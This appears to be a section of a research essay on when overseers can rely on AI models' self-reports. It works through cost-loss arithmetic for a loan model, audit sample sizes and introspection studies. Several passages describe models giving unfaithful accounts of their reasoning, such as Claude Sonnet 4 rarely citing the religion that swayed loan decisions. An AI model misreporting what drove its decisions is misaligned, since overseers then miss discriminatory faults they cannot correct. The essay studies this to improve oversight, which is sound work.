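Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 decisions by a loan model, 50 of which are faulty because they depended on a forbidden factor. Reviewing a decision costs 1 and always reveals a fault if there is one, while each fault the overseer misses costs 50. The overseer could review only the decisions in which the model's report names a forbidden factor. Suppose the report also wrongly names one in 5% of the 950 clean decisions.

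| Policy | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | -1.58 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Rely on a report that catches 60% of faults | 77.5 | 1,000 | 1,077.5 | -.08 |
| Rely on a report that catches 80% of faults | 87.5 | 500 | 587.5 | .43 |
| Rely on a perfect report | 50 | 0 | 50 | 1 |

Relying on the report becomes better than reviewing every decision at a catch rate of about 63%. The two approaches differ only in the decisions that the report doesn't flag, which the overseer skips. Skipping a decision saves 1 but loses 50 if the decision is faulty, so it makes sense only if fewer than one in 50 of the unflagged decisions is faulty. At a catch rate of 63%, the overseer skips about 18.4 faulty decisions and 902.5 clean ones, so about one in 50 of the skipped decisions is faulty.

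The required catch rate changes greatly with the circumstances, even if the report always flags 5% of clean decisions.

| Cost of a miss | Faulty decisions | Best policy without a report | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | Review nothing | 11% |
| 20 | 5% | Either | 5% |
| 50 | 5% | Review everything | 63% |
| 500 | 5% | Review everything | 96% |
| 50 | 1% | Review nothing | 10% |

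When Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications, it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the religious detail had changed the decision. A report with that catch rate would cost the overseer in the first example about 2,244, more than twice as much as reviewing everything. If each miss cost only 10, the same report would be slightly better than no report.

Richardson points out that the model assumes users can put a number on every consequence and care only about the average cost. A lender can't lawfully discriminate to save money on reviews, so neither assumption fits it well. An overseer can allow for this by setting a very high cost for a miss, which pushes the required catch rate towards 100%. Real reviews also miss some faults. If they revealed only 80%, reviewing everything would cost 1,500, and a report would need to catch only 54% of faults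 to do better.

### Why a correlation can't set the pass mark

A correlation doesn't determine the catch rate, the rate of false flags or the cost of a miss. The report that omits age correlates with the loan model's revealed weights at .99, but an overseer who relied on it to find age discrimination would miss all 50 faults, at a cost of 2,500, the same as for reviewing nothing. A report of +30 for income, +50 for debt, -10 for savings, +60 for job tenure and -20 for age has a correlation of -.10, yet it is exactly right about age.

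Under the assumptions used earlier, a report with a correlation of .74 has about a 35% chance of giving the wrong direction for a weight as small as age's. Suppose the overseer can identify the faulty decisions if the report has the direction right, but finds none of them if it is wrong. Allowing for the same false flags, relying on the report would cost about 955 on average, slightly less than reviewing everything. But the reported weights describe a policy that applies to every decision, so the same mistake would affect them all. The cost would be about 98 if the direction is right and about 2,548 if it is wrong. An overseer of hundreds of lenders might accept that risk, but an overseer of only one probably shouldn't.

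Matching the human correlation of about .80 wouldn't settle the matter either, since people's reports might also be too inaccurate for the purpose.

### Reports that give probabilities

A model can instead report the probability that a forbidden factor changed each decision, and each overseer can choose a cut-off for review. A review costs C, and skipping it costs, on average, L times the probability of a fault, so the overseer should review whenever that probability exceeds C/L. In the first example, C/L is 1/50, so the cut-off is 2%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, at least around the cut-off.

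The cost-loss model also shows what the Brier score measures. Let p be the reported probability, let y be 1 if the decision is faulty and 0 if it isn't, and let c be the overseer's cost-loss ratio. With L set to 1, an overseer whose ratio is below p reviews the decision and pays c. An overseer whose ratio is above p skips it and pays y. Perfect information would have reduced the cost to cy. Averaging the extra cost over all ratios from 0 to 1 gives

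p²/2 + y(1 - p) - y/2 = (p - y)²/2

This is half the Brier penalty, so the Brier score suits a group of overseers whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a result that Richardson credits to Murphy. Real ratios tend to be low. Richardson cites estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads. For five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which occurred 2% of the time, the Brier skill was only 0.06, but the value to the users who benefited most was about 0.6. A report with low Brier skill on a rare forbidden factor may therefore still be useful to an overseer who fears misses.

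Scores that ignore the cut-off have the opposite problem. The observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* had an average AUROC of .907 in detecting behaviour such as flattery and cheating. Suppose a loan model's reports separated faulty decisions from clean ones equally well, and that the scores in each group followed a normal distribution with the same spread. The overseer in the first example could then choose between these cut-offs:

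| Cut-off | Faults caught | Clean decisions flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 59% | 5% | About 1,100 |
| Cheapest for this overseer | 93% | 33% | About 550 |

With the strict cut-off, relying on the report costs more than reviewing everything. With the other cut-off, it costs just over half as much, even though the overseer unnecessarily reviews a third of the clean decisions.

### How many checks an auditor needs

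An auditor has to estimate the catch rate from a limited number of checks, and a perfect record on a few of them proves little. If the report misses a fault in a share p of cases, the chance of finding no misses in n independent checks is (1 - p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

n × ln(1 - p) = ln(0.05), so p ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 checks without a miss. With one miss in n checks, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/n, so the auditor needs about 470 checks in total.

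Which decisions an auditor should check, and how many, depends on the claim being tested. In the first example, the report is worth using if fewer than 2% of the unflagged decisions are faulty, so the auditor should check about 150 unflagged decisions. To test a claim that the report misses fewer than 1% of faults, the auditor needs 300 faulty decisions. At a fault rate of 5%, finding them would take about 6,000 random decisions. Planting the forbidden factor in test cases is quicker, but the test cases must resemble real ones.

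Requiring no misses can also reject good reports. With a catch rate of 80%, about 1.1% of unflagged decisions are faulty, which is below the 2% limit. Yet 150 checks would turn up no misses only about one time in five. An auditor who wants to accept such reports reliably has to run more checks and allow some misses.

Random checks may include few cases from the group that matters. If a tenth of applicants are 62 or over, 300 random checks include about 30 of them, and finding no misses among those 30 shows only that the miss rate for that group is below about 10%. Asking repeatedly about the same application doesn't help much, because the checks are no longer independent. Even if the introspective observer had made no errors on its 40 cases of cheating on coding tasks, its true error rate could have been as high as about 7%.

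Each check can be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues needed several experiments per investigation because they had to discover what caused a behaviour. An auditor who already suspects that age affected the decisions needs only one experiment per application, though it may have to be run many times. Karvonen and colleagues also found that another investigator model could produce successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus.

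### When a score carries over to unchecked cases

The calculation applies to unchecked decisions only if the auditor drew the checked ones at random from the same population. Even a random sample can mislead if the report influences which factors the auditor tests. The model, the question and the kinds of applicant must also stay the same. *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes the same problem in weather forecasting, warning that a cut-off chosen using past forecasts may have less value later if conditions vary or the original sample was too small.

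Small changes to a test can make a large difference to how accurately a model reports on itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its internal activity as it processed one of them, and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at layer 0, but only 37.7% when they made an equally strong change at layer 6. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. An auditor who had tested the model only at layer 0 would have badly overestimated its accuracy at layer 6.

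The wording around a question can also affect a model's report. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models' self-reports shifted when a description was framed in terms of relief, although the state of the task was the same. The paper allows that the framing may have changed the model's internal state, so that the new report was faithful, much as a patient may truthfully report less pain after taking a sugar pill. Either way, an auditor shouldn't assume that a score from one prompt will hold for another.

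A report can also be accurate because it tracks something other than the factor it describes. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared models' numerical ratings of their emotional states with measurements of their internal activity. A rating was often more closely related to the measurement for a different state than to the measurement for the state being rated. Similarly, a loan model's report of age's influence might track job tenure instead. The report would look accurate as long as older applicants had longer tenure, but it would be wrong for an older applicant who had just changed jobs. Test cases that vary age and tenure independently would expose this.

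### Whether the source of an accurate report matters

Such failures raise the question of whether an overseer should care how a model produces an accurate report. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, considers Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with instilled weights the most carefully controlled positive result. But fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about their preferences as well as the preferences themselves. The models could then report accurately by recalling those facts rather than by observing the process behind a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

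*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes the problem more generally. Researchers can test a model's reports by changing its internal state and checking whether the report changes too. Causal bypassing occurs when the intervention changes the report by a route that doesn't pass through that state. For example, training a model to seek risks might also teach it that it is risk-seeking. If it later stopped seeking risks, it would still report being risk-seeking.

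Morris and Plunkett thought one kind of experiment avoided the problem. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic had injected a concept into Claude's internal activity and asked Claude whether it detected an injection. Injecting a concept such as "bread" seemed unlikely to directly cause a model to report an injection. Morris and Plunkett later added that even this test might not rule out bypassing.

Singh and colleagues then added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers injected nothing. In the original kind of test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected some injections and rarely reported one in ordinary trials. But they often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection. The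 models may have been responding to anything unusual, which was enough to do well when injections were the only unusual trials.

Oversight needs accurate reports, whatever makes them accurate. The cost-loss calculation uses only the catch rate and the rate of false flags, so its result would be the same if the model had memorised a true description of itself. An overseer who can keep checking new decisions has little reason to settle first the philosophical question of whether the model is introspecting.

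Whether a report draws on stored facts or on the model's actual state matters when conditions change faster than the overseer can check. Suppose the report that caught 80% of faults relies on stored facts, and a quarter of the faults now come from a new kind of case that those facts don't cover. The catch rate falls to 60%, and the cost of relying on the report rises from 587.5 to 1,077.5, which is more than the cost of reviewing everything. Morris and Plunkett make the same point about safety, arguing that training can't supply stored knowledge for every situation, whereas a report that depends on the actual state could remain accurate in new ones.

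Guo and colleagues provide some evidence for this difference. They copied pieces of internal activity from one prompt into another and measured how each change affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at .89 in the model whose explanations had changed along with its behaviour, and at .53 in the model trained without a limit on behavioural drift, whose explanations fitted its old behaviour better. When they added ordinary training data, such as real chat logs or warm, empathetic replies, behaviour and explanations shifted together, although they had not updated the explanations used in training. Each model handled only one narrow kind of question, so the result may not extend to a loan model.

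A report that depends on the real decision process can still be inaccurate, since a model could observe the process and describe it badly. Conversely, Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of their accurate models may be "correct confabulators", whose reports are right but don't come from the process they describe. For a loan model, an auditor can handle both cases by repeating the checks after every update. Auditors can't do this for behaviour too rare to observe or for claims about purely internal reasoning, so evidence about how a report was produced may be the only basis for trusting it.

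### What each view would accept as a pass

Researchers haven't agreed on how accurate a self-report must be for an overseer to rely on it. Plunkett and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Mayne and colleagues each measure accuracy differently, and none proposes a minimum score. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, from the evaluator Transluce, compares its observer with other methods instead of a fixed standard. Atkinson and colleagues chose their cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.3 only to create two clearly different groups for an experiment.

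The table tests the four loan reports against one possible pass mark for each view, except the predictive view, which has two. The baseline for skill here is the average revealed weight.

| View and pass mark | Halved | Sign-flipped | Omitting | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation: r of at least .90 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Error: skill of at least .80 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
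| Decisive factors: correct sign on age | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Predictive: gain of at least .50 when all factors vary | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Predictive: 90% correct when only age varies | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

An overseer looking for age discrimination would want the halved and noisy reports to pass and the other two to fail. Only the test of age's sign and the prediction test on pairs that differ in age give those results. Raising the pass mark for correlation to .98 would make matters worse, because it would reject the noisy report and still accept the omitting one.

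The cost-loss model can replace some of these arbitrary pass marks. On the decisive-factors view, the overseer in the first example would require a catch rate above 63% if the report flags 5% of clean decisions. On the error view, the same overseer would require that fewer than 2% of the decisions given a fault probability below 2% turn out to be faulty. On the predictive view, someone who has read the report would have to pick out the decisions that would change if the applicant's age changed, well enough that fewer than 2% of the remaining decisions are faulty. The model can't set a pass mark for correlation, because reports with the same correlation can have any catch rate from 0 to 100%.
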